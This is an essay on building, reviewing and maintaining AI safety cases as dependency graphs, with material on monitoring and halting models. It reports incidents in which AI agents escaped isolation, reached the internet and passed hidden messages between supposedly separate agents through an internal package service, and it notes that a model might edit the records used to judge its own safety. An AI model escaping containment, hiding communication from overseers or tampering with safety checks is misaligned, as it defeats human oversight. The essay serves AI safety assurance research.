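Tools that propose defeaters come closest to testing substantive assumptions. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked for every reason to doubt it. The claims came from a case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beams and a smaller case about whether a drone has enough battery charge for its mission. Human analysts had already listed 123 defeaters for the two cases.

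GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the human analysts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17. The researchers found that the model had difficulty identifying defeaters that challenge an implicit assumption. For example, one claim about the collider depended on the unstated assumption that the loss of a 10 MHz signal was the right thing to monitor. The human analysts questioned this because a similar signal could give a false all-clear, but GPT-3.5 did not raise the issue.

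The model did produce five plausible doubts that the drone's analysts had not listed. One was that the drone might use extra power avoiding interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. This is a real omission, and the model found it from the claim and its general knowledge, without a graph.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, question what a model's matches with published examples prove. The examples are older than the models, so a model may be repeating its training data. They are also much smaller than real safety cases. Some of the "defeaters" are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which a safety analysis should find anyway. Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments and concluded that none had demonstrated the models were effective. They suggest comparing the models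 with a cheaper aid, such as a checklist of common defeaters for human reviewers.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) avoids some of these problems by studying practitioners. Eight practitioners used a model's suggestions while developing assurance cases, and added about 32% of the suggestions to their cases. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from people. The model and the people therefore each found defeaters that the other missed, though adding a defeater to a case does not prove that it matters.

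Experts also disagree about what makes a defeater good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of 171 defeaters that a model wrote for a car's cruise control and the collider. The experts rated how well each defeater described the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. For cruise control, they gave the same rating to 42 of 75 reasons (56%), but both gave most reasons the top mark, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. They agreed most on location, but only moderately. Rohlinger and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings, but it can be no better than the judgements it learns from.

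### Would the gains carry over to safety cases?

Explicit premise links would probably help AI reviewers find some errors in safety cases. The olympiad solution used a result as if it were stronger than it was, and a safety case contains the same mistake if "unable" means something stronger in the top claim than in the evidence. A model given the two statements side by side could detect the difference without much expertise in hacking. The rewriting stage could also help by showing where a broad conclusion rests on narrower evidence, as in DeepMind's scheming case.

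Most of the doubts about M concern whether the premises are true. The conclusion of the skill branch follows from its premises, so a model that checks only that step should accept it. But this check can't show whether the testers drew out M's full abilities (A), or whether low scores would rule out noticeable help to novices if they did (B). A mathematician can state unproven premises as conditions of a theorem, but a developer has to show that A and B are true.

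Hiding the rest of the document could make a review worse. The shop's earnings are only a distraction in the pencil problem, but the hidden part of a safety case may contain evidence against a premise, such as an appendix note that the testers had no web browser. A reviewer who saw only the skill branch would miss that note. Ought's human judges, who also saw one step at a time, often failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

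One remedy is to check the facts separately from the logic. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that builds a tree of premises, compares factual claims with evidence retrieved from outside sources, and uses a logic solver to test whether the steps are consistent. For a safety case, a search could find a public counter-example such as the CrowdStrike failure, but not training records that only the developer holds, like those that weakened one of Anthropic's assumptions after METR asked about it.

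Inductive steps are a further difficulty. Barkallah and colleagues' checker tests whether a module's proof establishes its conclusion. Most steps in a safety case only make their conclusions likely, so a strict checker would flag nearly all of them, and someone would have to decide which gaps are serious. Calibration identifies the serious gaps in proofs, and without it the method did worse than an ordinary review. Serious gaps are harder to identify in safety cases because even experts disagree about how good an objection is.

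The trial proposed for human reviewers would also work for AI models. One group of runs would use the original prose, another the same prose with the premises of each step marked, and a third only the step and its premises. Giving each group the same model and the same number of calls would separate the effect of the links from the effect of shorter context. The cases should include real flaws as well as planted ones, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that models spotted planted errors more easily than real ones. The flaws that outside reviewers found in DeepMind's case would be good candidates if the models had not seen the review in training.

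## What can stay hidden even in a complete-looking graph?

Most of the experiments above tested whether reviewers could find errors in what an argument states. But a system can still be dangerous even when every claim in the graph has something listed under it as support and no doubts remain open. The safety case for the Nimrod shows several ways this can happen.

### One hazard left open, another never listed

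On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached an enclosed bay low in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave examined 30 years of the aircraft's history for *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

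Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case missed the key dangers, but its hazard list did include a fire caused by the hot-air pipe (H73). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which says BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". H73 was both, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable", a rating Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong. A program that compared the hazard list with a graph of the argument could have flagged H73 while it was still open, along with the other open hazards.

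Other errors would have been harder to find this way. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, describes several of them:

| In the safety case | In reality | Would a graph reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| H73 was still open | The pipe could ignite leaking fuel | Yes, as a hazard with nothing to show that anyone had dealt with it |
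| A system in the bay would detect and put out fires | The bay had no such system | No, the false claim would look like support |
| The pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout flights | No, only someone who knew how crews flew the aircraft would notice |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight | No, someone would have to check the maintenance records |
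| Nothing about fuel from a valve just ahead of the bay | Fuel from the valve could run back along the fuselage into the bay | No, because no node refers to it |

The last row matters most, because Haddon-Cave concluded that the valve was the most likely source of the fuel. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from it during refuelling and seep back into the fuselage further aft. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

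The usual answer to this objection is that finding hazards is a separate job. Engineers study the system, its records and the people who use it, and list the hazards before anyone compares them with the argument. In one method, they examine an aircraft zone by zone and consider how neighbouring parts could affect each other, even if the parts belong to different systems. Engineers using this method would have considered the valve and the hot pipe together.

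Comparing the graph with a list of hazards is only useful if the list comes from a different source. If the developer of model M copies the hazards in the graph from the company's own list of cyberattacks, the two will match and both will leave out fraudulent emails. A bank's fraud department would probably name that hazard. So a graph alone can't reveal a missing hazard, and a separate hazard analysis helps only to the extent that the analysts know things the developer doesn't.

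### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

According to the Military Aviation Authority, everyone involved in the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were documenting something they already knew.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. As Hawkins summarises her concern, people who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and tend to ignore evidence against it. Her 2011 testimony to a US Senate committee, *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, also describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that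 a system is safe but spend little time making it so.

Few people in the field dismiss the problem of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases but call this risk credible. Hobbs writes that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not assume safety.

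Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, gives the best-known reply in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is an important concern but says that British and Australian regulators deal with it by challenging each case rigorously. He also disputes Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, saying he found no source for it. He cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identified hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. But the 2003 review covered perceived benefits, and both Wilkinson and Leveson say that few rigorous studies exist.

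The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose representatives signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the reports. Outside reviewers therefore help only if they read the material and are willing to object.

### Attaching and answering a defeater

Another way to counter the bias is to make doubts part of the case. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe how their software does this. The argument for M can illustrate the steps.

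Suppose a reviewer is uneasy about assumption A, that testers got as much out of M as real users will. The reviewer attaches a new node to A. The node's text can at first be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". A then counts as unsupported, and the developer cannot close the case.

The reviewer then investigates and makes the doubt specific, for example "hobbyists have a tool that the testers lacked". Under this defeater goes a subcase, a small argument for or against the doubt. The reviewer might include evidence that the tool makes similar models much better at hacking. The defeater can then be in one of four states:

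| State of the defeater | Example | What happens to A |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet investigated | Nobody has tried the tool with M | Unsupported |
| Refuted | New tests show that the tool makes no difference to M | Supported again |
| Sustained | With the tool, M scores above the danger threshold | Unsupported until the developer changes the argument or the system |
| Accepted as a residual risk | The tool helps a little, and the developer judges the effect too small to matter | Treated as supported |

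The developer can refute a defeater by attaching a second defeater to it or to part of its subcase. The developer might object that the reviewer's evidence about the tool comes from much larger models. A refuted defeater no longer affects the result but can stay in the graph as a comment, so the next reviewer with the same worry doesn't have to start again.

Once a developer marks a doubt as a residual risk (the last row of the table), the software treats the doubt as false, and the top claim can regain its support even though nobody has answered the doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues allow this only if someone justifies it and judges the risk insignificant, but the software cannot check whether the justification is good.

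Even when every listed doubt has been answered, the list can be short because few people looked for doubts. The software treats each step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. A step that nobody has read therefore counts as supported, just like one that experts have tried and failed to defeat. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis and leave search methods to a separate document.

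#### Ruling out every way to be wrong

Eliminative argumentation builds the whole case out of doubts. Instead of collecting reasons to believe the top claim, T, the author lists the ways in which it could be false and refutes each one. The logic is:

1. If T is false, then at least one of D₁, D₂, … , Dₙ is true.
2. D₁, D₂, … , Dₙ are all false.
3. Therefore, T is true.

For M, D₁ might be that the testers lacked a tool, and D₂ that the tests left out a skill novices need. Asking how T could fail is better than asking only for support, because it gives the author a reason to look for problems.

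But line 1 still contains the premise that the author has thought of everything. If fraudulent emails are not on the list, line 1 may be false, and refuting everything on the list does not establish T. In their worked example, Bloomfield and colleagues attach a defeater to a premise of this kind, stating that the author may have overlooked some cases. Such a defeater cannot prove that anything is missing, but the developer must respond by explaining how people searched for missing cases.

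Two reviewers who read a safety case separately can roughly estimate how many flaws they have missed. If one finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* of the flaws were found by both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Two readers in Greenwell and colleagues' study found 31 distinct flaws in three safety cases, including about five that both caught. If each reader found 18, the estimated total would be 18 × 18 / 5, or about 65, so more than half of the flaws would still be undiscovered. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to see. If both readers mostly catch the obvious ones, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. It also doesn't account for hazards that neither reader knows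 enough to recognise.

A counter-case goes further than a list of defeaters because it is a full argument for the opposite conclusion. For M, its writer would try to show that the release *will* help novices, and would have every reason to bring up fraudulent emails. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case did something similar on a small scale when they used the CrowdStrike failure against one premise. If the same team wrote the counter-case a week before release, they would probably overlook the same things they overlooked in the original. Defeaters and counter-cases reduce confirmation bias when they are written by people who want to find a problem, and recording those people's doubts lets an outsider see whether anyone looked for one.

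### A flaw that nobody can locate

A well-informed person could point to each problem described so far. Sometimes, though, a critic knows that an argument is wrong but cannot say where.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). They were working on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims, and the judge settles the dispute by checking just one. For the method to work, the honest debater must be able to steer the judge to a faulty claim in the opponent's argument.

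This can fail, for example, in a debate about whether a large number is prime. Suppose both debaters can test whether a number is prime but cannot find its factors. The number is the product of two large primes, but the dishonest debater claims it is prime. To support this, the debater divides all possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor.

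Only one of these million claims is false. The honest debater's test shows that the number is not prime, so one of the claims must be false, but the test doesn't show which one. If the honest debater picks a range at random, the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it. The judge also can't accept the objection "there is a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument.

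A dependency graph of this argument would be complete, with all million claims on it. Each claim is necessary, so the deletion test would mark every one as load-bearing and wouldn't help reviewers find the false one. Safety cases are much shorter, but their steps are much harder to check than arithmetic. A case with 200 plausible steps could contain one serious error that reviewers suspect because the conclusion is implausible but cannot find. An AI system could draft such a case without being dishonest if its training had rewarded it for text that reviewers accept.

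#### Asking for estimates instead of the error

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, but never has to find the error. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

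In the example, the estimator can assign each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. The million doubts add up to 1, so the conclusion has no support under the sum-of-doubts method. The dishonest prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but doesn't know where the factor is either.

But it can also work against an honest prover. Suppose the number really is prime, and the prover divides the possible factors into the same million ranges. The estimator could give the same estimates. Each would be wrong by only one in a million, which is far too little for a debate to settle, but together the errors would remove all the support for a true conclusion.

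Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a condition they call stability. Roughly, the honest side must have an argument whose conclusion would hardly change if the probabilities of the smaller claims shifted slightly. When such an argument exists, the honest side can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

Two invented arguments with 100 parts show what this requires. In both, the estimator lowers the probability of each part from 100% to 99%, and the parts are independent:

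| What the conclusion needs | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 parts | 100% | 37% |
| Any 90 of the 100 parts | 100% | More than 99.99% |

The first argument is unstable, unlike the second. Many safety arguments are more like the first, because they claim that the developer has dealt with every hazard on a list. Independent backups make an argument more stable, which is another reason for M's developer to add user vetting.

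Prover-estimator debate is thus a good answer to the obfuscated arguments problem when an argument can survive some errors, but the problem remains for a long chain of necessary claims. The answer also relies on a theorem about idealised debaters. Human reviewers would need to produce testable probabilities, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source of such numbers for safety arguments.

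### A diagram that reassures too much

The last objection is that a diagram can make a weak case look strong. Haddon-Cave warned nuclear engineers about GSN in 2017. He had seen GSN drawings yards long, and said that complexity offers "a false comfort". He also pointed out that the top goal in a GSN diagram is normally that the system is safe, so an author may start from that conclusion and build the argument to fit it.

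Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped to develop GSN, shared this concern and listed the "illusion of pictures" among seven traps for safety case authors. In his view, coloured and hyperlinked diagrams make both authors and readers overconfident, although the number of nodes doesn't measure how good the argument is.

Another of Kelly's traps is a diagram that shows too little of the argument. An author writes the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and draws an arrow to the hazard log as evidence. A program that looks for unsupported claims finds none, but the argument about each hazard and what the engineers did about it is hidden inside one node. BAE Systems could have drawn the same arrow for the Nimrod while 40% of its hazards were still open.

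Giving each hazard its own node would show which ones are still open, but with several hundred hazards the graph would be yards long. Haddon-Cave preferred a single short case backed by a single risk register. That can work if someone links the two, so that the claim about all hazards cannot count as supported while any entry in the register is open.

#### What AI safety cases leave off the page

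In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that safety cases for frontier AI risk becoming "paper safety", the term for documents like the Nimrod safety case that merely confirm a decision. They reason that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, but that this record supports AI safety cases only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it. They think developers have mostly not adopted those methods.

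Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers start the argument too late, once they have a finished model to test. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. A comparable safety case for M would explain how the developer chose M's training data to limit its hacking skills, who could have halted the training, and what will happen until M is withdrawn. They also object to writing separate cases for separate stages, such as initial training, since a decision at one stage can change the risks at another.

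M's graph could state and support every premise needed for its top claim and still include nothing about training. METR's questions about Anthropic's training records show why this omission matters.

AI researchers can fairly reply that many of these documents are sketches and templates meant to show what an argument could look like. Feakins and colleagues accept that the testing methods are rigorous and that the researchers do not intend to rubber-stamp anything. OpenAI has also called for safety documentation during training, which is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want. Still, their point about scope is sound. Fixing the scope requires widening the top claim or adding claims about earlier stages, and checking the existing nodes would not reveal the need for either.

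#### Prose and tables

In *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (2017), Emily Heavner and Michael Holloway of NASA question whether the argument should be a diagram at all. They point out that readers must first learn what each symbol means and where to start, and that some will not make the effort. A reviewer who doesn't may approve a graph without having followed it.

They offer two alternatives, a table and a "monograph". The monograph has four parts:

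1. The top conclusion, with any assumption that applies to the whole argument
2. An indented list of the premises
3. The argument for each premise, starting at the bottom so that readers see the support for a premise before they rely on it
4. A glossary

The list runs from the top down, while the argument runs from the bottom up. Heavner and Holloway cite studies in which readers learning from a text solved problems better when the outline and the text were in different orders.

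They also recommend stating each assumption only once, at the highest conclusion it applies to, because repetition can make an argument seem stronger than it is. Under that rule, the monograph for M might begin:

> We argue that releasing M will not noticeably help novices carry out cyberattacks, because either M lacks the skill to help or its safeguards prevent it from helping. We assume throughout that our testers got as much capability out of M as real users will.

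These two sentences show as clearly as a graph would that both branches depend on A, and they state the "or" explicitly. The problem with the developer's original paragraph was therefore its arrangement, not its use of prose.

Under the rule, a specialist who turns straight to the safeguards chapter of a long document will not see A there, just as a reader of a GSN diagram can miss an assumption attached higher up. A graph with a separate arrow from A to each branch avoids this problem.

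Heavner and Holloway do not claim that either of their formats is better. They suggest that the monograph suits people new to a system, and that the table may suit experts because it can leave out steps between conclusions. Filling in such gaps helps people learn, according to research they cite. It is riskier in a safety review, because an expert may supply a missing premise so easily that they never think to ask whether it is true.

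## What would developers and auditors have to do to make such graphs useful?

AI developers face growing pressure to justify their safety decisions, but they can mostly choose how to lay out the argument. Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. They would include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

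OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends the idea to the rest of a model's life. The company has introduced safety cases, and a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. These details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

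The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

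The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires more information about the argument itself. Developers who sign its safety chapter send regulators a report on each model that poses systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. The report must justify in detail why those risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

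None of the three appears to require developers to record which premises each claim rests on. The EU code comes closest, because the failure of a load-bearing assumption is the kind of condition it covers. A developer could respond with the results of a deletion test. But a paragraph of general caveats might also satisfy the code, and readers could not tell which claims those caveats affect.

### What a reviewer would need to see

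A reviewer first needs a top claim precise enough to be false. Model M's claim, that its release "will not noticeably help novices carry out cyberattacks", leaves room to argue about what is noticeable. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had to invent their own threshold for severe harm. OpenAI has since published one for systemic risk: more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. With that threshold, M's claim might read:

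> Until the next review on 1 June, public access to version 3 of M through our website will not enable a novice with less than $30,000 to cause a cyber incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

This claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out smaller crimes. A reviewer can see that at once and ask for a second claim to cover them.

The reviewer also needs a description of the system and its setting, because the same model may need a different argument in each place where people use it. OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage, as 日本時事新聞 summarises:

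| Stage | Setting | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Access to the internet, the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Individuals and organisations outside the company | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

Alignment here means that the model itself behaves as its developer intends, and classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests or actions. Evidence that the isolation works could provide most of the support for a research-stage case, but almost none once staff start using the model. An author who adapted the research-stage case for staff use would have to replace that premise with others.

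Each step then needs a warrant, the reason its evidence supports its conclusion. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and someone might cite this as evidence that the company can stop a misbehaving model before it does harm. That step needs two more premises, that monitoring will detect the misbehaviour promptly and that someone will then promptly give the order. In September, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since made the halt automatic when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For that kind of misbehaviour, the step still depends on detection but no longer on a person's decision.

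Finally, the reviewer needs to know the status of every assumption and every piece of evidence, including evidence the developer cannot publish. Detailed results of safeguard tests could help attackers, so a public safety case will have gaps. A label such as "red-team report" reveals too little about what fills a gap. The developer of M could instead publish an entry like this invented one for E2, the safeguard tests:

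| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role in the argument | Supports R (the safeguards refuse to help), together with A |
| What it is | Report on six weeks of attempts to get past M's safeguards |
| System tested | M version 3 with input filter version 12 and no web browser |
| Result that would have undermined R | Usable help with any attack on the published list |
| Withheld | The prompts that came closest to working |
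| Who has read it in full | The outside auditor, who confirmed the version and the result |
| Status | Supported, with one open doubt about prompts in languages other than English |

A reader who never sees the report can still ask whether the list of attacks was long enough, or whether users will have a browser.

The entry's reliability depends on how much the auditor could access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that will assess its models, alignment and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about what they may publish and when. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers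 worry it won't be enough* (2026). Auditors with partial access should list which nodes they checked, which they could not check and why. Otherwise their signature may seem to cover the whole graph, just as QinetiQ's seemed to cover Nimrod reports that its representatives had not read.

### Keeping the graph current

A safety case can go out of date when anything it describes changes. Someone then has to find the affected claims and reopen them, which means treating them as undecided until a reviewer has looked again. For M, where A is the assumption about testers and B is the premise that low scores rule out noticeable help, the work might look like this:

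| Change | Reopen first | Then recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains M's input filter | E2 | R and T |
| The developer gives M a web browser | E1, E2 and A | S, R and T |
| Hobbyists publish a better way to run M | A | S, R and T |
| Criminals start selling a kit that does the hardest part of an attack | B | S and T |

In the first and last rows, T may keep its support through the other branch during the review. The software should therefore distinguish a claim awaiting review from one that has lost its support. Otherwise, every small change would block the release, and staff would soon learn to override the software.

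A program can trace a change only through recorded dependencies. Lean extracts these from the code, but whoever writes a safety case has to record them, including the versions of the model, safeguards and tools behind each test result. Someone also has to watch for changes outside the company, such as changes in the equipment criminals use, and decide which nodes they affect.

IT之家 reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, a developer should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring outputs, and undo the effects if necessary. A record of those uses would also help with safety cases. If M had learned from another model's data and the developer later found that model to be misaligned, every claim that relied on M's training would need to be reviewed.

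OpenAI's security incident in July shows how much depends on what the graph includes. During a cybersecurity test, research models escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had left files in Artifactory, an internal service for fetching software packages, to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate. They had also reached the internet through it. A safety case might have claimed separately that the agents could not communicate and that they could not get online. A graph could have shown that both claims depended on Artifactory, but only if someone had thought of it as part of the containment.

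Blockport reports that OpenAI will reconsider its EU reports at least every six months and revise them when a model's capabilities or integrations change. Six months is a long time for a model whose users keep finding better ways to run it, so the revisions prompted by changes matter more. Those revisions work only if someone can tell which changes affect the argument.

### A graph that updates itself

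The Composable Assurance Framework is designed to automate much of this work. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao argues that assembling safety cases by hand is too slow for systems that change weekly or daily. In Zhao's framework, each test produces a machine-readable record of the property tested, a description, the measure, the result, the evidence and the conditions under which the result applies. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the tested file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches, so no one can apply an old result to a new version unnoticed.

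Rules link the records into a directed acyclic graph. When a component changes, the program follows the links forward, rechecks whatever depends on that component and reuses stored results for the rest. The time for a full check grows with the number of records plus the number of links, so Zhao expects checking a graph with thousands of records to take seconds.

Zhao's example is a chatbot that looks up documents before answering. It starts with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and the developer adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The program calculates the new accuracy automatically:

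(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

After release, the rate of factual errors in the chatbot's answers rises from 2% to 5%. The limit is 3%, so the program alerts an engineer. Because the rate is also above 4%, the program reinstalls the previous version of the chatbot.

Zhao describes this walk-through, which uses illustrative figures, as a proof of concept. Zhao reports that the prototype blocks releases that break a stated policy, but gives no measurements of how well it works. The example also doesn't test whether the rules are sound, and three of them rest on doubtful assumptions.

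The average of 0.92 weights accuracy by the number of documents, but users care about the accuracy of answers. If half their questions concerned the new documents, the relevant accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80, or about 0.88. The rule that defines a "truthful" chatbot requires accurate documents and a search tool that finds the right ones, but it omits the premise that the chatbot's answers match what the documents say. Zhao suggests that errors rose because users had moved on to topics the documents covered poorly. If so, reinstalling the previous version may not help, because it would face the same questions.

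A program would apply all three rules instantly and consistently, and the graph would look well maintained. For judgements that software cannot make, Zhao adds a node that counts as supported only when an expert has reviewed the matter and signed it. Experts need to review and sign the rules as much as the test results.

Automatic gates also create a security problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone could cause harm by attacking the assurance infrastructure. A model that helps staff with their work may have access to the company's source code and infrastructure, so the developer would have to stop it from editing the records used to decide whether it is safe to release.

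### Extracting links from documents

Most safety arguments are written in prose, so another approach is to have a language model find the links between claims. An undated essay, *Safety Cases Are Dependency Graphs That Nobody Maintains*, proposes a system called Scholion that would extract claims and their premises from research papers and safety documents, connect them across documents, and trace the consequences when one fails. Its developer uses Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as an example. The decision to deploy a model depends on an assessment of its capabilities, which depends on a schedule of tests, which depends on informal forecasts of how fast capabilities will grow. The essay quotes Anthropic describing its forecasting methods as "open research questions".

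Scholion is one developer's proposal. The developer has built prototypes of the interface and traced some claims by hand, but has not yet run the planned tests. The essay is unusual in setting out what would count as failure:

| Claim to test | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Software can extract arguments | F1 above 70% for claims and above 50% for links | Human experts barely agree with each other (κ below 0.4) |
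| Software can match claims across papers | More than 60% of matches correct, and more than 40% of real matches found | Too many false links for the graph to be useful |
| The graph helps with safety cases | A researcher finds a non-obvious weakness faster than in prose | Experts consistently prefer their existing tools |

The first success and the first failure are both plausible. The essay cites F1 scores of 35–70% for existing software that extracts whole arguments, and κ between 0.35 and 0.63 for human experts. F1 combines the share of proposed items that are correct with the share of real items found, and κ measures agreement beyond chance.

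The pass mark for links looks too low for tracing consequences. A program could reach an F1 of 50% by finding half of the real links, even if half of the links it proposed were false. The Anthropic example has four claims joined by three links. If the program had a one in two chance of finding each link, independently of the others, it would recover the whole chain only one time in eight. People would have to check and complete the graph before anyone relied on it.

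The third test is closest to what safety reviewers need to know, but it would measure only speed. A graph that helped reviewers find one weakness quickly might distract them from others, so the test should also count how many weaknesses they find and miss.

### Fitting a review into a release schedule

Extraction is cheap. The Scholion essay estimates that processing 50,000 papers would cost $200–$400. Human review takes most of the effort. The review of DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months for one argument, equivalent to roughly three weeks of full-time work for six people. That is feasible before a major release if the developer plans for it, but not for every update.

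Keeping the graph up to date can reduce review work, but it saves the least time on new models, when the schedule is likely to be tightest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety case has 200 claims and each takes a reviewer one hour, so a full review would take one person five weeks. If a new input filter affected 15 claims, rechecking them would take about two days. But a new model might affect 160 claims, because most of the evidence came from tests of the old one, and rechecking those would take four weeks.

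Developers could also have some warrants reviewed and settled while M is still in training, leaving only the results for the final weeks. A reviewer does not need M's scores to judge whether the hacking tasks resemble real attacks or whether the danger threshold is sensible. Setting the threshold early would also make it harder to choose a convenient one after seeing the scores.

### Would it change what companies do?

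Experts disagree about whether safety cases have much influence on developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies could use them to make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deploy a system, and that regulators could use them to check compliance. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the safeguards safety case that M's argument draws on, expects them to help mainly by making researchers think more clearly. In the near term, he favours reports of known risks, because safety cases take more work and set a stricter condition for continuing development.

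Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects the effects on companies to be real but fairly small, especially at less responsible ones. Like Leveson, he worries that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias. He would rather companies gathered evidence that could convince people of a danger, and he doubts that a failed safety test alone would change anyone's plans.

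OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, which shows that a large developer will accept a costly delay. But it did so after its monitoring caught an agent that had got online, not because a reviewer had found an unsupported claim. A graph gives nobody the power to stop a training run or a release. OpenAI has proposed vetoes that would let senior managers stop a training run, but those managers work for the company.

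If Clymer is right, developers should draw the graph themselves, and early, even if no outsider ever reads it. If safety cases are to constrain companies, someone must decide in advance what happens when a claim that the case depends on loses its support. A graph could serve either purpose in a document that isn't called a safety case. A risk report that concludes the risk is low also rests on premises, and its authors could link them in the same way.

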